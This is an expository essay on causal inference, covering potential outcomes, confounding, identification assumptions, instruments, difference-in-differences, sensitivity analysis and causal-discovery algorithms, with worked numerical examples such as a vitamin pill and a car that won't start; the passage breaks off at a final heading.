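# Experiments, Predictions and Statistical Identification as Grounds for Causal Claims

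## Why can the same data fit different causal stories?

A causal claim is a claim about what would happen to one thing if another changed. Doctors rely on such claims when they prescribe a drug, economists when they advise on a minimum wage, and climate scientists when they attribute warming to carbon dioxide. Causal inference is the study of how to establish these claims and measure the effects they describe. Records show only what happened, while a causal claim also covers what would have happened otherwise. Researchers fill this gap with controlled experiments, testable predictions, or statistical analysis that rests on assumptions about how the data arose.

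### What a causal effect is

Suppose a person either receives a treatment (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), and some outcome then either occurs (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0). Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1), which would follow treatment, and Y(0), which would follow no treatment. The causal effect of X on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The statistician Jerzy Neyman used potential outcomes in the 1920s to analyse randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended the idea to non-experimental data in 1974.

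In their textbook *Causal Inference*, the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins (2020) illustrate the definition with two imaginary heart patients. Zeus receives a new heart and dies within five days, though he would have lived without it. If Y = 1 stands for death, his Y(1) is 1 and his Y(0) is 0, so the transplant's effect on him is 1. Hera also receives a new heart but survives, as she would have without it, so the effect on her is 0. Both effects depend on a stated alternative. Hernán and Robins point out that "the effect of aspirin" has no meaning until someone specifies the comparison, for instance 150 mg a day for five years against none.

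No one can observe the outcome for the same unit (a person, a plot of land, a machine) both with a treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), so no one can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. Even someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on is assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, and would start to doubt this if the light had been flickering all evening.

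Averages partly solve this problem. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a population. Because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, this is also E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. We can therefore use data from some people to learn about the first mean and data from others to learn about the second, but whether those data give the right information depends on who received the treatment.

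### Association and confounding

A treatment X and an outcome Y are associated when the outcome is more or less common among the treated than among the untreated. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) differs from P(Y = 1 | X = 0), where the bar means "among those with". An association compares two groups of people, each under the treatment it actually had, whereas a causal effect compares the same people under two treatments.

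Hernán and Robins illustrate the difference between association and causation with a table of both potential outcomes for each of the twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die if all twenty received heart transplants, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero (six members would be harmed and six saved). Thirteen members actually receive transplants, and seven of them die (54%). Of the seven who do not, three die (43%). Anyone with only those records would suspect that transplants increase the risk of death. But seven of the thirteen recipients would also have died without surgery, so the recipients were already at higher risk than the others.

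Whatever put that group in more danger and also made its members more likely to receive a heart transplant is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces an association between them. Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In another of Hernán and Robins's examples, aspirin halves the risk of death, but doctors prescribe it mostly to people with heart disease, so aspirin takers die one and a half times as often as everybody else. A physician who mistook this difference for the effect of aspirin would withhold a drug that saves lives.

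In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) quotes a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. Its policyholders lived longer on average than customers of insurers that served the general public, but the company wrote that buying a policy would not lengthen anybody's life. The association was real and useful to an actuary, but worthless as advice on how to live longer. Cartwright argues that the difference between useful and useless advice depends on causal laws, which no list of associations can replace.

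### Recording a treatment and setting it

In an observational study, the investigator records who had which treatment without assigning it. In a randomised experiment, the investigator assigns treatment at random, for example by tossing a coin for each participant, so that the two groups start out alike apart from luck. This assignment is an intervention, meaning a change made from outside to the treatment X that affects the outcome Y only through X.

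The word "only" matters in that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both a falling barometer and a coming storm, so the two go together. If someone moves the needle by hand without regard to the pressure, its link with storms disappears. But if the person first checks the pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle still predicts storms without causing them, because the pressure determined where it was set. A drug trial can mislead in a different way. If the attention that comes with the pill makes patients feel better, they will recover after taking the drug even when the chemical is inert.

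The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = 1) for setting X to 1 by intervention, to distinguish this from observing that X is 1. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the frequency of the outcome among people who happen to have the treatment, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the frequency of the outcome if everyone were given the treatment. The two probabilities differ in the case of the barometer needle.

### Two stories for one set of figures

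An invented example makes the problem exact. Let X be taking a daily vitamin pill and Y be good health ten years later. In a large population half the people take the pill. Among the takers 60% are in good health, and among the others 30%:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.6 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.3.

In story A, the pill raises everyone's chance of good health from 0.3 to 0.6, and the people who take it are otherwise no different from those who do not. The average treatment effect is 0.3.

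In story B the pill has no effect. Half the population has a hidden trait U, such as a habit of looking after oneself. People with the habit usually take vitamins, P(X = 1 | U = 1) = 0.8, and people without it seldom do, P(X = 1 | U = 0) = 0.2. The habit also improves health through diet and sleep, so P(Y = 1 | U = 1) = 0.7 and P(Y = 1 | U = 0) = 0.2, whether or not people take the pill. A thousand people would then divide as follows.

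| | People | Take the pill | Takers in good health | Do not take it | Non-takers in good health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit (U = 1) | 500 | 400 | 280 | 100 | 70 |
| No habit (U = 0) | 500 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 500 | 150 |

An investigator who has no record of the habit sees only the bottom row, where 300 of the 500 takers (0.6) and 150 of the 500 non-takers (0.3) are healthy. These figures are the same as those for the effective pill, even though this pill is useless. The rates differ because people with the habit are more likely to take the pill. Of the takers, 80% have the habit, so their rate of good health is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Only 20% of the non-takers have it, so their rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3.

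The stories differ in what happens when someone sets X. If all thousand people in story B take the pill, the 500 with the habit still have a 0.7 chance of good health and the 500 without it a 0.2 chance, which gives 350 + 100 = 450 healthy people. The sum is the same if nobody takes the pill. So P(Y = 1) is 0.45 under both do(X = 1) and do(X = 0), and the average treatment effect is zero. In story A, 600 people are healthy under do(X = 1) and 300 under do(X = 0).

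Collecting more records of the same kind would not help distinguish the two stories, because both imply the same percentages: 30% of people take the pill and are healthy, 20% take it and are not healthy, 15% do not take it and are healthy, and 35% do not take it and are not healthy. A sample of a million would only make the estimates of those percentages more precise. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe this as an identification problem, in which even a large sample may leave a causal question unanswered.

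### How many stories fit?

Many other causal stories besides A and B fit the same records, including one in which the pill does harm. In this story, the habit is distributed as before. People with the habit have a 0.9 chance of good health without the pill and 0.75 with it, while people without the habit have a 0.15 chance without the pill and none with it. The rate of good health is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6 among takers and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3 among non-takers. These rates match the records, but the pill lowers everybody's chance of good health by 0.15.

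Potential outcomes show how much these stories can differ. Half the population took the pill, and 60% of them were healthy, so they contribute 0.3 to E[Y(1)]. We don't know how the other half would have fared on the pill. They could add anything from 0 to 0.5, so E[Y(1)] lies between 0.3 and 0.8. By the same reasoning, E[Y(0)] lies between 0.15 and 0.65. The average treatment effect could therefore be anything from −0.35 to 0.65. The data rule out effects outside this range, but they don't show whether the pill helps or hurts.

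The causation might also run the other way, with healthy people more inclined to buy vitamins. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events occur together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or they share an earlier common cause. His example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works it out in numbers. Suppose that the two share tainted food one night in ten, and that each then has a 0.8 chance of illness, against 0.1 on other nights. Each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The association vanishes among nights with tainted food, and among nights without it, because one actor's illness then doesn't change the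 probability of the other's.

Mathematically, a hidden factor of this sort always exists. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that for any set of two-valued variables with a joint probability distribution, there is a hidden variable that accounts for all the associations among them. Their construction gives the hidden variable a separate value for each combination of observed values. For the vitamin data, it would sort people into four types, one for each pairing of pill and health, and treat the type as the cause. Suppes and Zanotti warned that such an artificial variable has little scientific interest. Because a hidden cause is possible whatever the data look like, its mere possibility is no evidence against story A. A rival story deserves attention when someone can say what the hidden factor is and why it should influence both X and Y.

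The same problem arises with variables that take more than two values. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on manipulability gives a pair of equation systems that agree on every correlation. To check this with numbers, let Y = 2X + e and Z = X + 3Y + f, where e and f are separate random disturbances. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + (3e + f), which does not contain Y. The rewritten system fits the measurements of X, Y and Z as well as the original does. Read causally, however, the original system implies that raising Y by one unit from outside would raise Z by three, while the rewritten system implies that it would not change Z. In the rewritten system, e plays the role of the hidden habit, since it affects both Y and Z.

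### Three ways to tell the stories apart

One way to tell the stories apart is to change X. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of a thousand people and give the pill to the 500 who get heads. If story A is true, about 300 of them will be healthy ten years later, compared with about 150 of the other 500. If story B is true, about 225 in each group will be healthy, because the coin toss will have made the habit about equally common in both.

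When nobody can assign the pill by coin toss, an investigator can check another consequence on which the stories differ. If the factory closes and the pill disappears from the shops, good health should fall from 45% of the population to 30% in story A and stay at 45% in story B. If the habit in story B is one of taking care, vitamin takers should also wear seat belts more often, which no vitamin could cause. Finding that they do would make story B more believable without refuting story A, since the pill might work and careful people might take it. Such a check is more informative the more sharply the stories disagree about its result.

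The remaining way is to assume that U is absent or that the investigator has measured it. If the habit is recorded, the apparent benefit disappears when takers are compared with non-takers who have the same habit status. Among people with the habit, 280 of 400 takers and 70 of 100 non-takers are healthy, which is 70% in both cases. Among people without it, the rate is 20% in both cases. If the investigator instead assumes that no such factor exists, the same records yield an effect of 0.3. Statistical identification shows that a causal effect can be calculated from observed data if stated assumptions hold. Cinelli and colleagues call these assumptions untestable by nature and say they must come from knowledge of the subject.

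These approaches overlap in practice. The experimenter with the coin has to assume that the toss affected health only through the pill, and the investigator who watches the factory close has to assume that nothing else changed that year. Holland argued that every solution to the fundamental problem, whether scientific or statistical, depends on assumptions that no one can test. If that is right, we need to explain why experiments have such a good reputation, and why people are confident in causal claims about smoking or the climate, where no one could run the decisive trial. We also need to ask whether the change to X, the successful prediction or the assumption is what mainly justifies a causal claim.

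## What does statistical identification prove, and what does it take for granted?

The vitamin records yield an effect of 0.3 if nothing else influences both pill-taking and health, and no effect if careful habits explain the difference. The arithmetic is right in both cases. Every proof of identification is conditional in this way. It starts from assumptions about how the data arose and derives an equation between a causal effect and a quantity that anyone could calculate given enough records. The derivation is mathematical, so a reader who accepts the assumptions has to accept the equation. The proof doesn't show whether the assumptions are true, which here depends on facts about vitamins and the people who buy them.

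The statistician David Freedman, in *From association to causation* (1999), described statistical inference in general the same way. If background hypotheses A, B and C hold, researchers can test a further hypothesis H against the data, but any doubt about A, B or C is also a doubt about H. He thought researchers should therefore examine their background hypotheses carefully but seldom did.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

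Suppose an investigator has recorded the habit U for all thousand people and wants to know E[Y(1)], the share who would be in good health if everyone took the pill. The records contain people's health after taking the pill only for those who took it. Two assumptions allow the investigator to use their outcomes to infer what would have happened to everyone else.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among units alike on the measured factors, who gets treated is unrelated to how they would fare with or without treatment. Here it means that careful people who take vitamins and careful people who don't would do equally well on average if both groups took the pill, and also if neither did, and that the same holds among people who aren't careful. Overlap requires that units of every measured kind could have been either treated or untreated, so that P(X = 1 | U = u) lies strictly between 0 and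 1 for every value u.

The derivation begins by splitting the population by habit. An overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of each group:

E[Y(1)] = Σ_u E[Y(1) | U = u] × P(U = u),

where Σ_u means "add up over the values of U". Each group contains takers and non-takers, and nobody knows how the non-takers would have done on the pill. By unconfoundedness, however, the takers in a group have the same average Y(1) as the whole group:

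E[Y(1) | U = u] = E[Y(1) | X = 1, U = u].

Overlap guarantees that the group contains some takers for the right-hand side to describe. And since takers did take the pill, their Y(1) is simply the outcome they had:

E[Y(1) | X = 1, U = u] = E[Y | X = 1, U = u].

The same steps work for Y(0) with the non-takers. Subtracting one result from the other gives the adjustment formula:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σ_u { E[Y | X = 1, U = u] − E[Y | X = 0, U = u] } × P(U = u).

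Every term on the right-hand side of the formula is a frequency in the records. In story B, where the pill is useless, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0. In the story where the pill does harm, it gives 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.9) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.15) = −0.15. Both results are correct.

Adjustment differs from the raw comparison only in its weights. In the raw rate of 0.6 among takers, the habit has a weight of 0.8, its share among takers. The formula uses its share in the whole population, 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Researchers can get the same figure by weighting individuals. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the measured factors, which is 0.8 for people with the habit and 0.2 for people without it. If each taker counts for one divided by this score, the 280 healthy takers with the habit count as 350 people and the 20 without it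 as 100, which makes 450 in a thousand. With many measured factors, the groups become too small to compare directly, so researchers fit equations to the data. According to Cinelli and colleagues, simple least-squares equations are still the most popular method.

When we write Y(1) for a person's outcome under treatment, we also assume that the outcome doesn't depend on who else gets treated. That is reasonable for vitamins but wrong for vaccines against infectious diseases, since an unvaccinated person is safer among vaccinated neighbours. Similarly, tutoring half a class may help the other half.

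Adjusting for more factors isn't always better. If a pill improved health by helping people sleep, comparing takers and non-takers who slept equally well would hide the benefit. The formula should include only factors that the treatment could not have changed.

### Instruments and parallel trends

When investigators suspect a confounder that they can't measure, they can look for an instrument, a factor that changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022) describes how the economist Joshua Angrist used the American draft lottery to study the effect of military service on earnings. The estimate is the difference in average earnings between draft-eligible and ineligible men, divided by the difference in the share who served. If eligibility raised that share by 0.2 and lowered average earnings by $200, the estimate would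 be −$1,000. To read it as a causal effect, a researcher must assume that eligibility was as good as random, that it made some men serve, that it made nobody less likely to serve, and that it affected earnings only through service. The last assumption would fail if some men stayed in college to escape the draft and college raised their pay. Even if all four assumptions hold, the estimate is the average effect only among men who served because of the lottery. It doesn't cover volunteers, or men who would have avoided service whatever their lottery number.

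Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group that can differ from the treated group at the outset. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour on 1 April 1992. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants there and across the border in Pennsylvania, shortly before the increase and again late in the year. They subtracted the change in employment in Pennsylvania from the change in New Jersey. Employment had risen slightly in New Jersey and fallen in Pennsylvania, so the estimated effect was, if anything, positive. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that employment in the two states' restaurants would have changed by the same amount if the law had stayed the same. A slump that hit only Pennsylvania would therefore bias the estimate, though a lasting difference between the states would not. The assumption has also failed in studies of job training,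 because trainees' earnings tend to dip just before they enrol and part of the later rise may be a recovery that would have happened anyway.

### What can data check?

Overlap is easy to check, because an investigator can count the takers and non-takers in each group. Suppose all 500 people with the habit had taken the pill. Then E[Y(0)] would be 0.5 × q + 0.5 × 0.2, where q is the unknown rate of good health those 500 people would have had without it. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, E[Y(0)] could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. Anyone who looked at the table would notice the empty cell, but someone who only fitted an equation might miss it, because the software would fill the cell by extending the pattern it found elsewhere.

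Some causal assumptions also have consequences that data can contradict. If air pressure drives both the barometer and the storm, and nothing else links them, barometer readings and storms should be unrelated among days with the same pressure. A meteorologist who found a relation would have to revise that account. Finding no relation is weaker evidence, because a rival account, in which the barometer controls the pressure and the pressure causes the storm, has the same consequence. Algorithms that search data for causes rely on such patterns, so they too can fail to distinguish rival accounts.

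Unconfoundedness has no such check, because it concerns how the non-takers would have fared on the pill. In *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) write the average treatment effect in terms of the make-up of the population, the outcome rates among treated and untreated people of each kind, and a pair of ratios. One ratio compares how the treated and the untreated would fare if treated, and the other compares how they would fare if untreated. Under unconfoundedness, both ratios equal 1. Better data could reveal the make-up of the population and the outcome rates, but no data could reveal the ratios, since each involves an outcome that never happened.

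In the vitamin example, before habits were recorded, the data were compatible with any average effect from −0.35 to 0.65. Recording the habit doesn't narrow that range, because we still don't know how healthy the 500 non-takers would have been on the pill, or the 500 takers without it. We get the single number zero by assuming that takers and non-takers with the same habit don't differ in any other way that matters.

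Regression equations also need assumptions about their error terms, and Freedman (2009), in *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, argued that data cannot validate the basic ones, such as the assumption that observations are independent. A test for dependence with a 5% false alarm rate is not guaranteed to detect it more than 5% of the time, unless the researcher can say in advance what form the dependence might take.

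### Chance error and bias

Researchers often cite a small P-value to support a causal claim. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not differ in the population. In the vitamin records, 60% of 500 takers and 30% of 500 non-takers are healthy. Chance typically produces differences of about 0.03 between groups of that size (the standard error), and the observed difference of 0.3 is more than nine times that. Its P-value is below one in a billion billion. Yet in story B the pill is useless. The P-value is strong evidence that takers are healthier than non-takers, but it doesn't show why. Increasing the sample to a million people would shrink the standard error to about 0.001 but leave the bias at 0.3.

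Freedman illustrated the point with a study that Marty Kanarek and colleagues published in 1980 on asbestos in drinking water. They compared 722 census tracts in the San Francisco Bay Area and found more lung cancer among men in tracts where the water contained more asbestos fibres, with a P-value below 0.001. They adjusted for income, education and several other factors, but they had no data on smoking. If people smoked more in the tracts with more asbestos in the water, the association could have arisen even if the water was harmless. The P-value could not be used to detect this, because it was calculated as though the equation left out nothing that mattered.

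The P-value was also a poor guide to chance error, because Kanarek and colleagues had tried more than 200 equations. If asbestos in water had no effect, the probability that at least one of 200 tests would give a P-value under 0.001 could be as high as 200 × 0.001, or one in five.

### Yule's paupers

Freedman's main historical example is a study from 1899 by the British statistician George Udny Yule. English local authorities supported poor people either inside poorhouses or outside them, and Yule wanted to know whether relief outside the poorhouse ("out-relief") increased the number of paupers. For the London districts between 1871 and 1881 he obtained this equation:

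ΔPaup = 13.19 + 0.755 ΔOut − 0.022 ΔOld − 0.322 ΔPop + residual.

Δ stands for the percentage change over the decade. Paup is the proportion of people on relief, Out is the number relieved outside poorhouses divided by the number inside, Old is the proportion of people over 65, and Pop is the population. The residual is the part of ΔPaup that the other terms don't account for. If two districts have the same ΔOld and ΔPop, but ΔOut is 10 points higher in one, ΔPaup is on average about 7.6 points higher there. Yule took this as evidence that out-relief caused pauperism.

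For the following decade the coefficient of ΔOut was 0.324, less than half its earlier value. Perhaps the effect of out-relief had weakened. If so, anyone who had used the first equation to plan policy in the 1880s would have been badly wrong, and could not have learned this from the first set of data.

The association could also have come about in other ways. Freedman suggested that a parish facing a temporary rise in pauperism might have decided against building a poorhouse and supported people at home, in which case pauperism caused out-relief. The relief policy of one district might also have changed the number of paupers in a neighbouring one. Yule knew that his equation couldn't rule out such explanations. After dividing the changes in pauperism according to what they were "due to", he added a footnote: "Strictly speaking, for 'due to' read 'associated with'."

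Freedman thought the deepest problem was using such an equation to predict the results of a policy. To predict what would happen if a district cut out-relief, a reformer would need the coefficients and residuals to stay the same when somebody deliberately changed ΔOut. This property is called invariance, and an equation can fit past data perfectly without having it. The equation 0.3 + 0.3X gives the exact rate of good health in the vitamin records in both story A and story B, but only in story A would it still hold if the government gave everybody pills.

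In Freedman's 2009 collection, his editors summarise his view of such models with a joke about a conjuror, who can pull a rabbit out of a hat only if somebody has first put one in. A researcher who fits a regression has to choose which variables to include, what shape the relation takes and how the errors behave. Freedman observed that neither data nor established theory usually dictates these choices. He still accepted some causal claims without experiments. His editors report that dozens of claims from observational data had convinced him, though not hundreds. He trusted detailed knowledge of a subject, and patient work to find natural variation and rule out rival explanations.

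### Making assumptions explicit

A defender of identification can accept nearly all of this and reply that every causal claim from observational data rests on assumptions, so it is better to state them. Yule's equation didn't include the assumptions under which 0.755 would be an effect. A modern analyst who assumes that the draft lottery affected earnings only through military service makes a definite claim that someone who knows about college deferments can dispute. Hull and colleagues separate such identifying assumptions from routine choices, such as how to weight subgroups, which a researcher can vary to see whether the answer changes. Cinelli and colleagues credit causal inference with sharpening research questions by clarifying the assumptions and the quantity the researcher wants. But stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and they also list excessive confidence in assumptions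 among the field's failures. One common mistake they cite is assuming, without a good reason, that every relevant confounder has been measured.

Sensitivity analysis is a way of working with an assumption that may be false. It measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the vitamin pill changes everyone's chance of good health by the same amount. Suppose also that an unrecorded trait raises that chance by g, with or without the pill, and that the trait is more common among takers than non-takers by a difference d in proportions. Then

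observed difference = true effect + g × d.

In story B, g is 0.5 and d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and their product accounts for the entire difference of 0.3. An investigator who doesn't know about the habit can still use the equation. A trait that was 60 percentage points more common among takers would have to raise the chance of health by 50 points to explain the whole association. One that was only 20 points more common couldn't explain it, because it would have to raise the chance by 150 points. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used a related argument in 1959 in the dispute over smoking and lung cancer.

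This is an advance on simply assuming unconfoundedness. Critics can ask whether a confounder of this strength exists, which is much more specific than objecting that there might be a confounder, and people who know about diet, income and vitamins can say whether it is plausible. The answer still depends on their judgement and on how the analyst has simplified the problem. For example, the equation above would change if the pill worked better for some people than for others.

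Dhawan and colleagues criticise the usual practice of looking for the smallest violation of assumptions, about either confounding or who is in the study population, that would reverse a conclusion. They argue that this violation may be one that rarely occurs, such as a population with higher family incomes but less education. They propose averaging over violations, weighted by how plausible each is given real data, and apply the method to a study of diabetes treatments and weight loss. This gives a more realistic picture of population shifts, which surveys can measure. It helps less with hidden confounders, because their plausible range has to come from indirect evidence.

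### Does better research design solve the problem?

In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer complained that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analysis seriously". Estimates often changed with small changes in the analysis, and he suspected that researchers kept adjusting it until they got a result they liked. He recommended sensitivity analysis. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in a 2010 article, *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, that economists had since found a better remedy in research design. Economists had learned to look for situations in which something close to chance decides who gets a treatment, and to build a suitable comparison group, instead of modeling why people choose the treatment.

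Hull and colleagues write that sensitivity analysis can reveal that a result is fragile but rarely suggests what to do about it. Reviews in the 1980s of research on how much union membership raises wages found estimates that varied too much to be useful, and elaborate models of who joins a union had done worse than simple regressions. The New Jersey study, by contrast, had a clear source of variation (a new law) and an obvious comparison group, so readers could tell which assumption to challenge. Many economists disliked its conclusion, and some called it unscientific, but it led to further studies, several of which also found that minimum wages had limited effects on employment.

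In *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia*, Leamer (2010) agreed that randomised and natural experiments can be extremely helpful, but thought that Angrist and Pischke had overstated their benefits. He argued that such studies also need sensitivity analysis and that extrapolating from them is hazardous. As an example, he said that before the recent financial crisis he and many others had used past data to conclude that house prices would fall very little even in a severe recession.

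Card's own work on immigration gives some support to Leamer's worry. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and roughly half settled in Miami, where they enlarged the labour force by 7% within months. Card compared Miami with four other cities and found that wages and unemployment had moved in much the same way. A year after publishing this, he and Joseph Altonji studied immigration to cities across the country. Immigrants tend to settle where earlier immigrants from the same place live, so Altonji and Card used past settlement as an instrument for new arrivals. They found that immigration substantially lowered the wages of native workers but did not change their employment.

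Both studies are clear about where the variation in immigration came from. Miami had a long history of absorbing Cuban immigrants, so the true effect there may have been smaller than elsewhere. Alternatively, the comparison cities may have been a poor guide to what would have happened in Miami, or the cities where immigrants had settled in the past may have differed from others in ways that affected wages. The estimates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

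## Can causes be found from patterns in data alone?

With adjustment, instruments and parallel trends, an investigator supplies a causal story and uses the data to estimate the size of the effect. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines described a more ambitious method, in which a computer program searches through possible causal stories and keeps the ones that could have produced the associations in the data. The investigator doesn't need to specify in advance which variable influences which, but does need to make two general assumptions about how causes and probabilities are related.

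### The Markov and faithfulness conditions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first influences the second directly, without acting through any other variable in the diagram. The graph for story B, where the vitamin pill is useless, is pill ← habit → health. The basic programs consider only graphs without loops, so no variable can influence itself through other variables.

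The causal Markov condition is the assumption that, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. In story B the habit is the only direct cause of health, so among people with the same habit status, knowing whether someone takes the pill should not help us predict their health. The records fit this prediction.

This works only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. Yule gave an example in 1903. Suppose half of all men and a tenth of all women have a trait that nobody inherits. If we pool equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter pairs, parent and child both have the trait in 13% of pairs, and only the parent has it in 17%. So 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it too, compared with 30% of all children. The trait looks hereditary because the graph leaves out sex.

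Spirtes and colleagues proved that the Markov condition must hold if each variable depends on its direct causes plus its own disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another. They added that engineers and mechanics rely on the condition whenever they trace a fault, as does anyone who runs an experiment. Without it, an association between the coin toss that assigns a treatment and the patients' recovery would not call for a causal explanation. They accepted that the condition appears to fail for some pairs of particles in quantum mechanics.

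Cartwright offered a more ordinary counterexample, a factory whose process works on 80% of the days it runs. When the process works, it makes both a chemical and a pollutant, and when it fails, it makes neither. On a day when the factory runs, the probability of both is 0.8, although independence would make it 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, replied that an imaginary factory can't refute a claim about nature. Spirtes and colleagues had already discussed a similar case, a television with an unreliable switch. Sound and picture are correlated even when we know that the switch is on, but they become independent once we also know whether the circuit closed. Cartwright's factory has no equivalent of the circuit, because she stipulated that its process works or fails by pure chance. The disagreement is about how often real systems produce joint effects by pure chance in this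 way.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that variables are independent only where the Markov condition requires it. It rules out influences that exactly cancel. Texas and Georgia once gave monthly payments to randomly selected people who had just left prison. A year later, police had rearrested them as often as other released prisoners. The project's leaders concluded that the payments had reduced crime, but had also discouraged people from working, which had increased crime by the same amount. Glymour and his collaborators thought it more likely that the payments had no effect. Cartwright objected that whether unemployment leads to crime is a factual question that nobody could settle without investigation.

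The mathematical defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. Let a be the direct effect of payments on crime, b their effect on work, and c the effect of work on crime. The total effect is a + bc, which is zero only if a = −bc. Spirtes and colleagues proved that in linear models such values have measure zero, so a person choosing a, b and c at random would have zero probability of hitting them. This argument is weaker when something adjusts the influences so that they cancel. For example, a thermostat makes a heater burn more fuel on cold days to keep a room at 20 degrees, so fuel use and room temperature can be unrelated even though burning fuel heats the room. Living bodies regulate themselves in similar ways.

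### What three variables can reveal

Spirtes and colleagues borrow Pearl's example of a car that won't start. Suppose that its battery is flat one morning in ten, that its tank is empty one morning in ten, and that these faults are independent. The car starts unless it has at least one of them. In 100 typical mornings it fails 19 times, 9 with only a flat battery, 9 with only an empty tank and once with both. Over all 100 mornings, knowing the state of the battery doesn't help us predict whether the tank is empty, but among the 19 failures it helps a great deal, because the tank was empty on all 9 mornings when the battery was charged and on only 1 of the 10 when it was flat.

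In the graph X → Z ← Y, X and Y are therefore independent overall but associated among cases with the same value of Z. If both assumptions hold and the graph omits no common cause, no other arrangement of arrows among three variables produces this pattern.

The other ways of linking X and Y through Z produce the opposite pattern, in which X and Y are associated overall but independent once we know Z. The vitamin records have this pattern, where X is the pill, Z is the habit and Y is health. Story B may be true (X ← Z → Y). Taking a pill every morning may lead to careful habits that keep people healthy (X → Z → Y). Or healthy people may find it easier to look after themselves, and then buy vitamins (X ← Z ← Y). All three graphs fit the records of the thousand people exactly, but they imply different results if somebody intervenes.

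| Causal graph | In good health if everyone takes the pill | If nobody takes it | If everyone acquires the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill ← habit → health | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| Pill → habit → health | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| Pill ← habit ← health | 45% | 45% | 45% |

From these records the program can only link the pill to the habit and the habit to health, without any arrowheads.

More variables can sometimes settle the direction of causation. Suppose we also record whether the car's owner gets to work on time, and that the car sometimes fails to start for reasons other than its battery and tank. Flat batteries are associated with lateness, but once we know whether the car started, knowing the battery's state doesn't help us predict lateness. If punctuality influenced starting, the battery and punctuality would be separate causes of one effect and would be independent overall, like the battery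 and the tank. Because the battery and punctuality are associated, starting must influence punctuality.

The same pattern rules out a hidden common cause of starting and punctuality, such as carelessness. If careless owners had more breakdowns and were also late for other reasons, a charged battery on a morning when the car failed to start would make carelessness more likely, and therefore lateness too. Researchers cannot test unconfoundedness with data alone, but they sometimes can if they also assume faithfulness.

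Spirtes and colleagues proved that two variables have a direct link if and only if they stay associated whichever of the other variables we hold fixed. A program can therefore search for these links by starting with every pair linked and removing a link whenever it finds variables that make the pair independent when held fixed. It then places arrowheads by looking for triples with the pattern of the battery, the tank and the failed start.

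When faithfulness fails, a program that infers causes from data can produce an absurd graph. In 1951 the statistician Edward Simpson invented figures for a treatment that appears to help both sexes. Among men, 4 of 7 untreated patients and 8 of 13 treated patients survive. Among women, 2 of 5 untreated patients and 12 of 27 treated patients survive. When the sexes are combined, half of each treatment group survives. If a large population had these proportions, the only graph to satisfy both conditions would be treatment → sex ← survival. Nobody would believe that a treatment and its result determine a patient's sex. Spirtes and colleagues agreed that background knowledge should take precedence over the program's output here, and a user can forbid particular arrows in advance.

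Besides independences, the way a variable is spread around its average can be a clue to causal direction. Suppose we toss two fair coins, score each 0 or 1, and call the scores X and e. Let Y = X + e. Whether X is 0 or 1, Y is equally likely to be half a point above or below its average for that value of X. But the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 0 or 2, we know X for certain, and if Y is 1, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So the data don't fit a model in which Y causes X and X equals a multiple of Y plus an independent disturbance. Glymour (2009), in *Causation and Statistical Inference*, reports that Shimizu and colleagues developed a method in 2006 that can recover a single graph from linear systems without assuming faithfulness. The method requires that the variables don't follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, under which this asymmetry vanishes, and that no common cause is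 missing.

### No causes in, no causes out

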